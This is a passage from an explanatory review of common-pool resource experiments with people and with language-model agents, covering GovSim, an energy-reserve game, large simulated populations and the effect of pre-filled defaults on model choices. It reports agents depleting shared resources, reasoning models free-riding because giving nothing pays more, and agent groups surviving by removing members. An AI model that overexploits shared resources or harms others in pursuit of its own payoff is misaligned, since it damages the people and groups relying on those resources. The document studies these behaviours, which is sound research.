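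In an early analysis in *Geographic proximity, information and common-pool resources*, Loheac, Sutan and colleagues found that people took about half a unit less per person from the local resource than from the national one. About 45% took the same amount from both resources, another 45% took more from the national one, and 11% took more from the local one.

The "local" resource was also shared by 10 people instead of 100, and any shortage would fall on people from the same city, so this is not a pure framing effect. Participants may have cared more about their neighbours, expected more restraint from them, or felt that their own choice mattered more in a small group. Since everyone answered both questions, some may also have thought they were supposed to treat the two resources differently. A cleaner test would ask some people about 10 users from their own city and others about 10 users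 from all over France. To test the word alone, experimenters would have to keep the same 10 users and call their lake "local" in only one version.

In the early analysis, recommending an amount to take reduced extraction of trees but not of fish. Tisserand and colleagues report that recommendations made the resource more sustainable overall. The results for fish make sense because players with fast regrowth were already taking less than the social optimum, so a recommendation to take three fish gave them little reason to cut back. But fish always grew quickly and trees slowly, so the experiment can't show whether people responded to the growth rate or to the kind of resource.

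The incentives also make it hard to say that anyone took too little. Each unit was a ticket in a draw for 300 vouchers worth €10 each. Because the number of vouchers was fixed, an extra ticket improved one person's chances only by reducing everyone else's. Participants won €3,000 in total, just over €1 each on average, however much they took. The social optimum therefore applied only to the imaginary fish and trees, and the group lost no money by falling short of it.

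### What games predict about real resources

A more direct way to judge the games is to compare people's choices in them with the state of a resource they manage. In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (2010), Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld had 679 members of 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia play a public goods game for money, and classified about a third of them as conditional cooperators. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests, measured by the number of young trees. Conditional cooperators also spent more time patrolling the forest, which may help explain this result.

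The result shows that people's choices in a short game can carry information about a resource they have managed together for years. But it doesn't prove that the forests did well because the people were cooperative. Managing a forest successfully may teach people to expect cooperation, and they may bring that expectation to the game.

Other evidence is less favourable. Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026), in *How well do economic games model collective climate action*, reviewed 165 sources on climate games. Two of the studies they cover compared people's cooperation in a game with their donations of carbon credits in a separate task, and found that the game may predict the donations poorly. The results from Ethiopia may differ because averaging over a whole group cancels out much of the noise in individual choices. The forest users also played with people from their own community, with whom they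 already had to cooperate, while carbon credits mostly benefit strangers.

Martin and colleagues identify several ways in which the games differ from climate action, and some of them apply to other shared resources too:

| Feature of the games | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Only students took part | 92 |
| Participants included people from relevant groups, such as policymakers or affected communities | 21 |
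| No communication between players | 141 |
| No existing level of cooperation at the start | 148 |
| Players cooperated by giving | 107 |
| Players cooperated by not taking | 31 |

Some of these differences probably make people cooperate less in the games than they would in real life. Real users of a forest can usually talk to each other, and talking helped both the Colombian villagers and students in the laboratory. Other differences probably make people cooperate more in the games. In almost all of them, people cooperated by giving up money, while protecting a resource usually means giving up time, convenience or an activity they enjoy. Martin and colleagues cite an experiment by Schütze and Wichardt in which people contributed less, and more of them free-rode, when they had to contribute effort instead of money. The fishers at the Dutch pond likewise gave up money but not fishing.

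Games can also change how people manage a real resource. Janssen and colleagues describe a groundwater game that researchers tried in 17 Indian villages, followed by a community discussion. A year later, residents understood groundwater management better than people in villages that had not played. Two years after a similar irrigation game, communities that had played reported more maintenance of their dams than communities that had not. In Laos, villages that played a game about pest control and discussed it afterwards lost 20% less of their harvest than other villages. These results come from combining games with discussion, so they don't show that the game alone would have been enough.

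The climate games provide little evidence about the effects of wording. In about half of the studies, researchers told players that the game was about climate change, and in about a third they used a neutral description. Martin and colleagues found no study that compared the two directly.

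## Simulations with learning agents and language models

Researchers can also replace the people in these games with programs. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) used agents that learn by trial and error, repeating whatever has earned them rewards. The later experiments below use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. These models read the rules in ordinary words and answer with an amount to take, so researchers can give them much the same instructions as people.

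### A lake shared by five copies

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, the lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but the stock doesn't recover if it falls below 5 tons. The agents can therefore catch 10 tons each every month. If each takes 12, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 80 and then 40, and the lake is emptied in the third month. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with a pasture or a clean river. The instructions avoid encouraging either cooperation or greed.

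The fish only double and five agents share them, so a selfish agent that ignored how the others might react would take as much as possible at once, as in Chapman's lake. If all five did so, each would catch 20 tons, compared with 120 tons over the year at the sustainable rate.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months, out of 15 | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 59 |
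| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 32 |
| Eight other models | 0 | 20 to 24 |

Four of the eight models in the last row exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, a much bigger error than taking 12 tons instead of 10. GPT-4o, the best model, earned a little under half of the difference between 20 and 120 tons. Chapman's students earned about 70% of the corresponding difference without being able to talk, though their lake had different rules.

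The agents may have overfished because they were selfish or because they didn't understand what their catches would do to the lake. To test understanding separately, Piatti and colleagues asked models how much to harvest without any group interaction. Even the best model chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Similarly, people in Moxnes's experiment overused a fishery even when they had sole control of it. Models that did better on Piatti and colleagues' test also kept the resource alive longer in the full game. But a more capable model would probably do better on both tasks whatever caused the collapses, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that misunderstanding caused them.

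Piatti and colleagues also tried to make agents ask "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a specified amount. On average, groups lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. The sentence prompts agents to imagine everyone acting alike, but it also gives them the safe limit, which most of them couldn't work out. This makes the result hard to interpret, as with the "Golden Rule" message in Martichuski and Bell's experiment. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini lasted one month without the sentence and, with it, did about as well as GPT-4-turbo. Since a single hint helped that much, the model probably lacked the number more than the willingness to hold back. Giving some agents only the number and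 others only the question would show which one helps.

Communication helped the models conserve the resource, as it helps people. Among the four models that had sustained the resource in more than a tenth of their runs, agents that couldn't communicate overused it by 22%. More than half of what the agents said was negotiation, and most conversations ended with a limit at or below the sustainable amount. Only about 1% of their remarks were excuses or reprimands, whereas Ostrom's human groups used repeated meetings partly to scold cheaters.

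The agreements were fragile. In one test, four copies of GPT-4o fished together for three months before being joined by a newcomer that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch nearly halved. But in some runs, the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### Newer models on the same lake

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, on a lake with the same size and growth. Each agent needed 7 units a round to survive and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short. The lake lasted all 12 rounds, with at least one agent left, in 72.5% of 40 runs. In 52.5% of runs, the lake lasted and no agent starved. The 72.5% figure is higher than any survival rate in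 the original GovSim, but agents that drop out stop fishing, which makes it easier for the others to keep the lake from collapsing.

The same models did much worse when the lake shrank. In the harshest version, its capacity fell to 56 units, so the sustainable catch was 28, enough for only four of the five agents. The lake lasted in 20% of runs, and in every group at least one agent starved or the lake collapsed.

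Rehm also let some groups write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. On the full-sized lake, this raised the share of runs in which nobody starved and the lake survived from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the experiment's six comparisons. On the shrinking lake, laws raised the share only from zero to 2.5%. It reached 27.5% when the models reasoned at greater length before proposing laws and voting, but all eleven successful groups kept the lake by reducing the number of users, each removing at least one member.

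### An energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave a similar problem to models that could not talk to each other. Four copies of one model each acted for an electricity user with its own generation and battery. Each user had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and wanted 10 kWh at night. Even after storing the whole surplus, each was 2.75 kWh short, so the four together wanted 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. Each user could also switch off up to 3 kWh of its night-time demand or give some of its surplus to the reserve.

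The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full. Like Chapman's lake, it refilled fastest at half its capacity. If the users asked for more than the reserve held, each received the same fraction of its request and covered the rest with expensive grid power. Heavy use also reduced the reserve's capacity.

The instructions told each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run while limiting both grid purchases and switched-off demand. They warned that draining the reserve would lower its future capacity "for everyone, including you", but didn't ask agents to preserve it. Each agent received the reserve's level and that day's expected inflow, but not the other agents' past actions or the length of the run, which was 24 rounds.

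The main experiment changed only how fast the reserve refilled. It measured the reserve gap, which is the average shortfall below the half-full level, as a fraction of that level. Rounds at or above the level count as zero shortfall. A gap of 0.4 means the average shortfall was 40% of the half-full level. Each figure is an average of ten runs.

| Most the reserve could regain in a day | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
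|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The reserve held when peak regrowth covered the 11 kWh that the users wanted, and fell in all three model families when peak regrowth was lower. Every run with a peak of 10 or 9.17 kWh had a larger gap than every run of the same model at 11. In 29 of the 30 runs with the slowest regrowth, the reserve ran practically empty, on average between rounds 14 and 20 depending on the model.

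The first two rows are weak evidence of restraint. The rules didn't let agents request more than their unmet demand, and at those refill rates the reserve could cover that demand in full, so no agent had to give anything up. The rows do show that the agents didn't drain the reserve for no reason, for example by misreading the instructions.

In the slowest condition, by contrast, a small sacrifice would have been enough. The users wanted 11 kWh a night and the reserve could regain 9.17, so each user had to switch off about 0.46 kWh of the 3 it could spare. Ignoring wear on the reserve, that comes to 44 kWh for the group over 24 rounds. If they drew all they wanted, the reserve would run out in round 10, and they would be about 160 kWh short over the rest of the run. The agents knew that there were four of them and could see the expected inflow, so each could easily have done its share by never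 requesting more than a quarter of that inflow.

### Would patient, selfish users have kept the reserve?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the models with two calculated benchmarks. In one, a planner has all four users follow the single rule that gives the group the best service over time. In the other, each user chooses the rule that is best for itself, given the others' rules. A rule sets three fixed fractions: the share of surplus to give to the reserve, the share of flexible demand to switch off, and the share of the remaining shortage to request.

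Both calculations depend on patience, written earlier as d, the value of a unit next round relative to a unit now. At d = 0.95, the planner keeps the reserve at or above half full in every condition of the main experiment. So do the selfish users, whose reserve gap depends on d as follows:

| d | Peak regrowth of 10 kWh | Peak regrowth of 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
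| 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.94 and above | 0 | 0 |

Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the depletion, because reasonably patient selfish users would have sustained the reserve. The models' gaps match those of selfish users with a d between about 0.90 and 0.92.

This differs from the calculation for GovSim, where a selfish agent would empty the lake, probably because the two games differ in how much one user can take. A fisher in GovSim can catch everything in the lake, so fish left behind may go to somebody else. In the energy game, nobody can draw more than their own unmet demand, so a user who holds back will find most of the saved energy still there later.

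Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the models as behaving like impatient optimisers, but note that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. The agents also weren't told how long the run would last, which could explain it too. A user who thinks that each round has a 10% chance of being the last should behave like one with a d of 0.90, and would expect about ten rounds. An agent that guessed the run would be that short could drain the reserve even if it understood regrowth correctly. Telling the agents the length of the run would test this.

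Impatience also explains the results poorly in another condition. When the reserve refilled quickly but the users also wanted more (16.2 kWh a night), the models' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72. Selfish users with a d of 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.19.

The selfish benchmark is also approximate. The search stopped once it found no change of rule that would improve a user's result by more than about 5%. It also considered only fixed fractions, so a user could not hold back for ten rounds and then take what was left. The planner's result doesn't depend on either limitation, and it is enough to show that the group could have avoided the depletion.

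### Hundreds of agents

Four or five agents are few compared with the number of AI assistants that might share an online service. Calling a model for every choice of every agent would be expensive, so in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each model write complete strategies in advance. The model first described a strategy in words and then turned the description into code, which played the game without calling the model again. Developers could read such a strategy and reject it before using it.

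Half the instructions asked for a strategy that was altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial, and the other half asked for one that was individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of both kinds for each of three games.

In the common-pool game, agents choose between restrained and intensive extraction for 20 rounds. With a stock S and n agents, a restrained agent takes S/(2n) and an intensive one takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, half the stock remains and the stock then grows back completely. If everyone extracts intensively in the first round, nothing is left.

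The instructions made a large difference. Across all possible histories of a short four-player game, GPT's collective strategies chose restraint 67% of the time and its selfish ones 15%. The figures were 51% and 28% for Claude, and 33% and 12% for Gemini. But in the common-pool game, the single word "collective" led all three models to write strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those written for the other three prosocial words.

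Groups containing only collective strategies from Claude or GPT did well at every size from 4 to 256. Gemini's collective strategies did well in groups of 4, but in groups of 64 their welfare was only halfway between the worst and best possible total payoffs. Adding selfish strategies lowered welfare, usually by more in larger groups.

Willis and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people copied successful assistants. A population of 512 users started with a mixture of models and instructions. In each generation, they played in randomly formed groups, and every user then compared earnings with one other user. The more the other had earned, the more likely the user was to adopt the same model and kind of instruction. After 2,000 generations, the results were:

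| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |

(In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes.)

The rules of the common-pool game help explain why group size matters so much. Suppose one agent extracts intensively in every round and the others always hold back. In a group of 4, the stock shrinks to less than half, and over 20 rounds the intensive agent earns only about 15% more than if it had held back too. If a second agent does the same, the stock collapses and both earn less than a third of what restraint would have brought them. In a group of 64, a lone intensive agent hardly affects the stock and earns about 97% more.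 The stock falls towards zero only when more than a third of the group extracts intensively. Until then, the highest earners are the agents depleting the stock, so agents that copy the highest earners also extract intensively.

Small groups also differ more from one another by chance. Some consist entirely of restrained agents and do very well, so other users copy them. But the good result in groups of 4 is also due in large part to one model, Gemini. By the end, 84% of the assistants in the common-pool game used Gemini, split almost evenly between collective and selfish instructions, and its selfish strategies also managed the resource well in groups of that size.

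The prediction assumes that users see what others earn, copy higher earners, have no loyalty to a product and face no cost of switching. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of risk rather than a forecast. Large groups still collapsed when the simulations varied how many games users played and how strongly earnings influenced copying.

### Starting norms and hidden payoffs

A language model that is given the formula for turning catches into earnings may repeat what it learned about such games from its training text. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) therefore withheld the formula in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, so agents had to learn from results how their fishing effort affected their wealth. Agents could pay to punish one another, saw how some of the others had fared, and proposed and voted on a rule for the group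 in each round. A run ended when the fish stock collapsed or the first agent starved, so agents could also fail by taking too little.

Each agent started with a norm that was either altruistic, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or selfish, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". When the stock grew slowly, altruistic norms helped larger models last longer, while smaller models failed early with either kind of norm. When the stock grew quickly, smaller models often lasted longer with selfish norms, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little to live on. Overall, the mix of starting norms accounted for only about 2% of the variation in survival time, while the choice of model accounted for 28% when growth was fast.

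Voting mattered more than the starting norms. Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the simulation for three of the models, whose groups lasted 21 rounds on average across all versions. Groups lasted 16 rounds when agents could neither vote nor see how others had fared, 18 when they could only see others' results, and 27 when they could only vote. The experimenters announced the winning rule but did not enforce it, so the vote was closer to the agreements that human groups reach by talking than to the binding votes in Hauser and colleagues' experiment. Seeing others' results may help less because agents can end up imitating whoever profited most from overfishing in the last few rounds.

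### Does more reasoning help?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that produce a long chain of reasoning before answering cooperated less in a public goods game than ordinary models did. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds, and in each round every agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, and none of their agents gave 5 tokens or fewer. Five reasoning models or settings contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. Agents running o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and often explained that giving nothing would earn them more.

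Two of the five reasoning results come from a single run each. The ordinary and reasoning models also differed in size and training, so something other than extra reasoning may have made the reasoning models less cooperative. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) compared 41 models, including reasoning and ordinary versions from the same families. On a scale from 0 at the social optimum to 1 at the Nash level, the reasoning versions were 0.02 further from the optimum than the ordinary ones. The margin of error runs from 0.07 closer to 0.11 further away, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

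Reasoning has often helped language models manage renewable resources. It improved survival on Rehm's shrinking lake, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lasted longest in Gupta and colleagues' fast-growing fishery. In the slowest-refilling version of the energy game, more reasoning cut Gemini's reserve gap from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no significant difference for GPT or Grok.

The structure of the games may explain the contrast. In a linear public goods game, a selfish player who thinks harder discovers that contributing never raises their own payoff. With a renewable resource, even a selfish player may discover that overuse will soon ruin their own supply. If so, reasoning makes agents better at pursuing their goals, which helps the group only when those goals align with its interests.

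Kumar and colleagues report that models came close to the social optimum in only 0.5% of cases in a common-pool game. Despite its name, the game works like a public goods game with a take frame. Ten players share 100 units, and each may take up to 10. The game triples whatever they leave and divides it equally, so a player who takes a unit has a net gain of 0.7, however much the others take. The social optimum is for everyone to take nothing, which is a stricter test than dividing a sustainable catch.

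### Small models, identical copies and selfish instructions

None of these experiments used the most capable models of late 2026. Two of the three models in the energy game and all three in the experiment by Willis and colleagues were small, cheap versions, and Kumar and colleagues tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters. In August 2026, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still used GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 in GovSim. Larger models have generally done better. In GovSim, only the strongest models sustained the resource, and Kumar and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size moved models about 0.06 closer to the optimum.

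Whether that trend continues depends on why the weaker models failed. If they couldn't work out a safe limit, stronger models should overextract less, as the GovSim results suggest. But better calculation won't prevent overextraction in a large group where each agent correctly works out that it gains by taking more.

In GovSim and the energy game, every agent in a group was normally a copy of the same model. This can make mistakes worse, because copies with the same information tend to err in the same direction. When people misjudge a resource independently, some take too much and others too little, so their errors partly cancel. But an agent that knew the others would choose exactly as it did would have every reason to pick the amount that is best for all. Agents in the energy game were told that all four users had the same role, but not that the same model was acting for each of them.

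The energy game also set self-interest as the goal. Its instructions told agents to limit how much demand they switched off, even though switching off demand was the simplest way to save the reserve. The result is therefore evidence about what happens when four operators each give an assistant such an order, and much weaker evidence about what the models would do under different instructions. A collapse doesn't require selfish instructions, since most models exhausted the resource in GovSim without them. Prosocial instructions don't always prevent one either, as Gemini's collective strategies showed in groups of 64. A useful next experiment would repeat the energy game with a mix of models in each group and instructions to keep everyone's supply going.

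## Experiments on prompt wording in language models

Telling a language model in a simulation to be selfish is an instruction that changes its goal, whereas a frame changes only how the prompt (the text the model receives) describes the game. An agent that takes more because its operator told it to maximise profit is following instructions, but if it takes more because somebody renamed the game, the operator has a problem that better instructions may not fix.

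Frames and instructions are harder to tell apart with language models than with people. Students in a laboratory earn money for their points, whatever the game is called. A language model earns nothing, so the payoffs matter only as far as the prompt gives it a reason to pursue them. If the prompt states no goal, a name like "Community Game" may be the best clue to what the user wants, in which case it works like a weak instruction.

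### Personalities, languages and names

Some experiments study only instructions. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) tested whether GPT models could act on prompts to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had three copies of a model play ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy either put 10 units into the pot or kept them. The prompts varied both an instruction, which described each agent as cooperative or selfish, and something closer to a frame, which was the language used (English or Vietnamese).

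Agents with a selfish personality contributed at most about 2% of the time in either English or Vietnamese. With a cooperative personality, the language affected some models. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, which cooperated 29 percentage points more in English than in Vietnamese. Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages.

The prompt template also instructed every agent to maximise its personal payoff, so the cooperative agents had conflicting instructions. The language may have influenced which one they followed. That would explain why it made no difference to the selfish agents, whose instructions agreed, although their contributions were also too close to zero to fall much further.

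A translation can also change what a model understands. In a prisoner's dilemma by the same researchers, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread small payoffs in Vietnamese and to maximise penalties it should have minimised. The evidence on which language increases cooperation is poor. In their main text, Huynh and colleagues associate Vietnamese with more defection in the prisoner's dilemma, but their appendix reports the most defection in English. GPT-4o's results in the public goods game come from only six runs. The experiment shows that translating a prompt can change how much models cooperate, but not that English makes them more cooperative in general.

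How a game is described within one language also matters. *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* (Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels, 2023) presents software that lets language models take part in economic experiments, and uses it to run prisoner's dilemmas under different frames. The frames changed what the models did, and when models played only one another, the pattern resembled the one found among people. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) cites this work and Lorè and Heydari's 2024 comparison of game structure and context as evidence that models respond to more than the payoffs. It then tests a much smaller change to the prompt in a common-pool game.

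### A number filled in beforehand

A default is a value that somebody has filled in beforehand and that the player can change. Online forms are full of them, and AI agents increasingly work through such forms. In the game that Montero-Porras and colleagues used, each of four players takes between 0 and 30 units:

payoff = (2.3 − 0.025X)x

This is the worked example on a smaller scale, without the outside alternative. The social optimum is 11.5 units each, the Nash level is 18.4, and at 23 each nobody earns anything. These amounts are in the same proportion as 25, 40 and 50 in the worked example.

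The prompt told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural experiment and asked it to make the choice it most preferred, answering only with a number. It included a short table of what the group would earn at different totals. In most conditions, it ended with a default such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one more sentence. The researchers tried six defaults (0, 11, 18, 23, 26 and 30) and four versions of the final sentence. They chose 26 because no theory recommends it, so a model that answers 26 is probably just following the default.

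A language model works by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text, and some providers let researchers see those probabilities. Montero-Porras and colleagues could therefore measure how likely each answer was without asking the same question hundreds of times. Their measure is the probability that a default adds to itself. For a default of D units,

pull = (chance of answering D when D is filled in) − (chance of answering D with no default)

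Suppose a model answers 26 with a probability of 0.05 when there is no default and 0.65 when 26 is filled in. The pull is then 0.60. The averages across models and defaults were:

| Version | Average pull, common-pool game | Sentence after the default | Average pull, contribution game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.53 | "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.41 |
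| Explicit | 0.70 | "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.43 |
| Permissive | 0.42 | "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.15 |
| System suggestion | 0.70 | "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.32 |

In the contribution game, four players with 50 units each lose 90% of their private accounts unless they contribute at least 60 units in total.

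All four sentences leave the model free to choose any number, yet the permissive one had the lowest average pull in both games. In the common-pool game, it had the lowest average for each of the six defaults, including the social optimum, so it weakened good defaults as well as bad ones. For some models, an operator who adds such a sentence to protect agents from a harmful default also loses most of the benefit of a helpful one.

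Qwen3.5-9B's answers depended heavily on the wording. With 26 filled in, it answered 26 with a probability of 0.27 after the neutral sentence, 0.90 after either the explicit sentence or the system suggestion, and almost zero after the permissive sentence. GPT-5.1 answered 26 at least 92% of the time with every wording. Llama 3.3 almost never answered 26. When the default was 18, however, it answered 18 at least 99% of the time, except after the permissive sentence, when it never did.

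The experiment is less informative about which words matter. The neutral sentence doesn't repeat the number 26 and the other three do, so repetition may explain some of the extra effect of the explicit sentence and the system suggestion. It can't explain the weak effect of the permissive sentence, which also mentions 26 twice. Each style of wording had only one sentence, so we don't know whether other permissive sentences would have the same effect.

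The prompt also gave the models no goal beyond choosing what they "most prefer". A model that receives a number from "the system" may reasonably treat it as a request. Adding an explicit goal, such as earning as much as possible for the group, would help to test this. If the defaults then no longer influenced the models' choices, the models had been treating them as instructions.

Montero-Porras and colleagues also found that defaults had more pull when they differed from the model's favourite among the amounts tested. With the neutral sentence, the average pull in the common-pool game was 0.58 for these defaults and 0.25 for defaults that matched the favourite. Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a default can raise an answer's probability by at most 0.3 if it is already 0.7. The same limit may help explain why defaults had less pull when the models could choose only 0, 15 or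 30, since each of three options usually starts with a higher probability than each of 31.

### Does wording matter more than the model?

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that the wording around a default matters more than which model receives it, but their averages don't support this. In the common-pool game, the averages for the four wordings run from 0.42 to 0.70. Their standard deviation is about 0.14, compared with about 0.4 across models and defaults within each wording.

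That larger figure combines differences between models with differences between defaults, so it doesn't settle the matter either. A fairer test uses the results for each model, averaged over the defaults:

| Model | Neutral | Explicit | Permissive | System suggestion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
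| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The model averages span 0.45, but seven model averages will tend to span more than four wording averages, so shares of the variation in the table give a better comparison. Differences between models account for about 38% of the variation and differences between wordings for about 33%, so on these figures the model and the wording matter about equally. The remaining 29% comes from particular combinations of model and wording. For example, GPT-5.4 followed defaults less after a system suggestion than after the neutral sentence, while most models did the opposite. For GPT-5.4 nano, even the permissive sentence increased the pull.

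They also conclude that nobody can judge a model's susceptibility from a single prompt, and this is much better supported. Qwen3.5-9B hardly responds to defaults presented with the permissive sentence but nearly always follows those presented with the explicit one, so a developer who tested only one wording would misjudge it. Montero-Porras and colleagues add that this makes such systems hard to certify. The difficulty is smaller for an operator who controls the whole prompt and can test the exact wording the agents will receive, and greater when the number and the sentence come from somebody else's website.

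### The same defaults with people

An earlier experiment tested two of these defaults on people. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, recruited 412 people online, who played the game for money in fixed groups of four. For the first five of ten rounds, some groups saw 11 filled in, others saw 23, and the rest saw no default. The researchers call 11 the pro-social default and 23 the self-serving one, but the players never saw those names. Average extraction was:

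| Rounds | No default | Default of 11 | Default of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 19.8 |
| Rounds 1–5, default shown | 15.9 | 15.1 | 18.8 |
| Rounds 6–10, default removed | 16.7 | 16.3 | 16.9 |

Both defaults shifted people's first choices. The lower one's effect disappeared after two or three rounds, while the higher one kept extraction up as long as it was on the screen. Once the experimenters removed the defaults, the three conditions no longer differed significantly.

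On the degree-of-cooperation scale, the default of 11 raised the score by about 12 points over the first five rounds, and the default of 23 lowered it by about 41. The default of 23 had more room to change the score because it was much further from what people chose without a default. But it also had a larger effect relative to that distance, moving people 40% of the way from the no-default average to the default, compared with 16% for the default of 11.

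The payoffs may explain this. A player who expects the other three to accept a default of 11 earns the most by taking 29 or 30. The default of 23, by contrast, brought average extraction to about the Nash level, where players have little to gain by changing. Payoffs can't be the full explanation, because the groups without a default stayed below the Nash level throughout.

The high and low defaults also affected different people. Before the game, the researchers measured how cooperative or selfish each person was by how they divided money with a stranger. The high default mainly led cooperative people, who would otherwise have held back, to take more. The low default had its clearest effect on selfish people, who took less for about three rounds.

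In *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, Fosgaard and Piovesan (2015) found a longer-lasting effect in a public goods game. They pre-filled participants' screens with a strategy of either giving nothing or matching what others gave. Most people didn't keep the default, but it still influenced the strategy they chose. In a later game without defaults, people who had seen the free-riding strategy cooperated less than those who had seen the matching one. Research on defaults in general calls for some caution. A large meta-analysis in 2022 found that changes such as defaults were among the most effective ways to steer choices, but another team reanalysed the data and found no evidence that such nudges work after correcting for publication bias.

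### Are models easier to move?

The two experiments by Montero-Porras and various colleagues allow a direct comparison, though only for the first choice:

| Change in extraction | Default of 11 | Default of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| People, round 1 | −1.5 | +5.4 |
| Models, single choice | −5.5 | +3.3 |

The models moved much further than people towards restraint, but less far towards overextraction. Switching from one default to the other changed extraction by about 8.9 units among the models and 6.9 among the people. The models were somewhat easier to move overall, but the difference was much smaller than the swings of a single model might suggest.

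The lower default reduced the models' extraction by 80 points on the cooperation scale, more than talking before every round achieved in Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's 25-token groups. But those groups played for many rounds and had to resist the temptation to exploit one another, whereas each model made a single choice and never learned what the others had done. This experiment doesn't show whether the effect on models would fade as it did in people.

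The conditions differed in other ways too. People had to pass a comprehension test, could try out choices in an on-screen calculator, and had to open a menu to change the default. The models had a six-row table and could write one number as easily as another. The models' average also covers only seven systems and excludes Anthropic's models and Google's Gemini, because the method needs access to the answer probabilities.

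Above all, people saw only the line with the number and none of the four sentences. The experiments can therefore compare how much a default affects people and models, but not how much its wording does. Comparing the effect of wording would require showing people the same four sentences.

### Time to think

Montero-Porras and colleagues switched off reasoning in the GPT models and told every model to answer without explanation. This gave them clean probabilities, but many agents now reason at length before they act. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) show in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* that such reasoning can matter a great deal.

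Researchers gave fourteen language models a task from an earlier study of people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can pay to uncover some of the prizes before choosing. In some rounds, the game offers one basket as a default. People chose that basket 51% of the time when it was not offered as the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default every time. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

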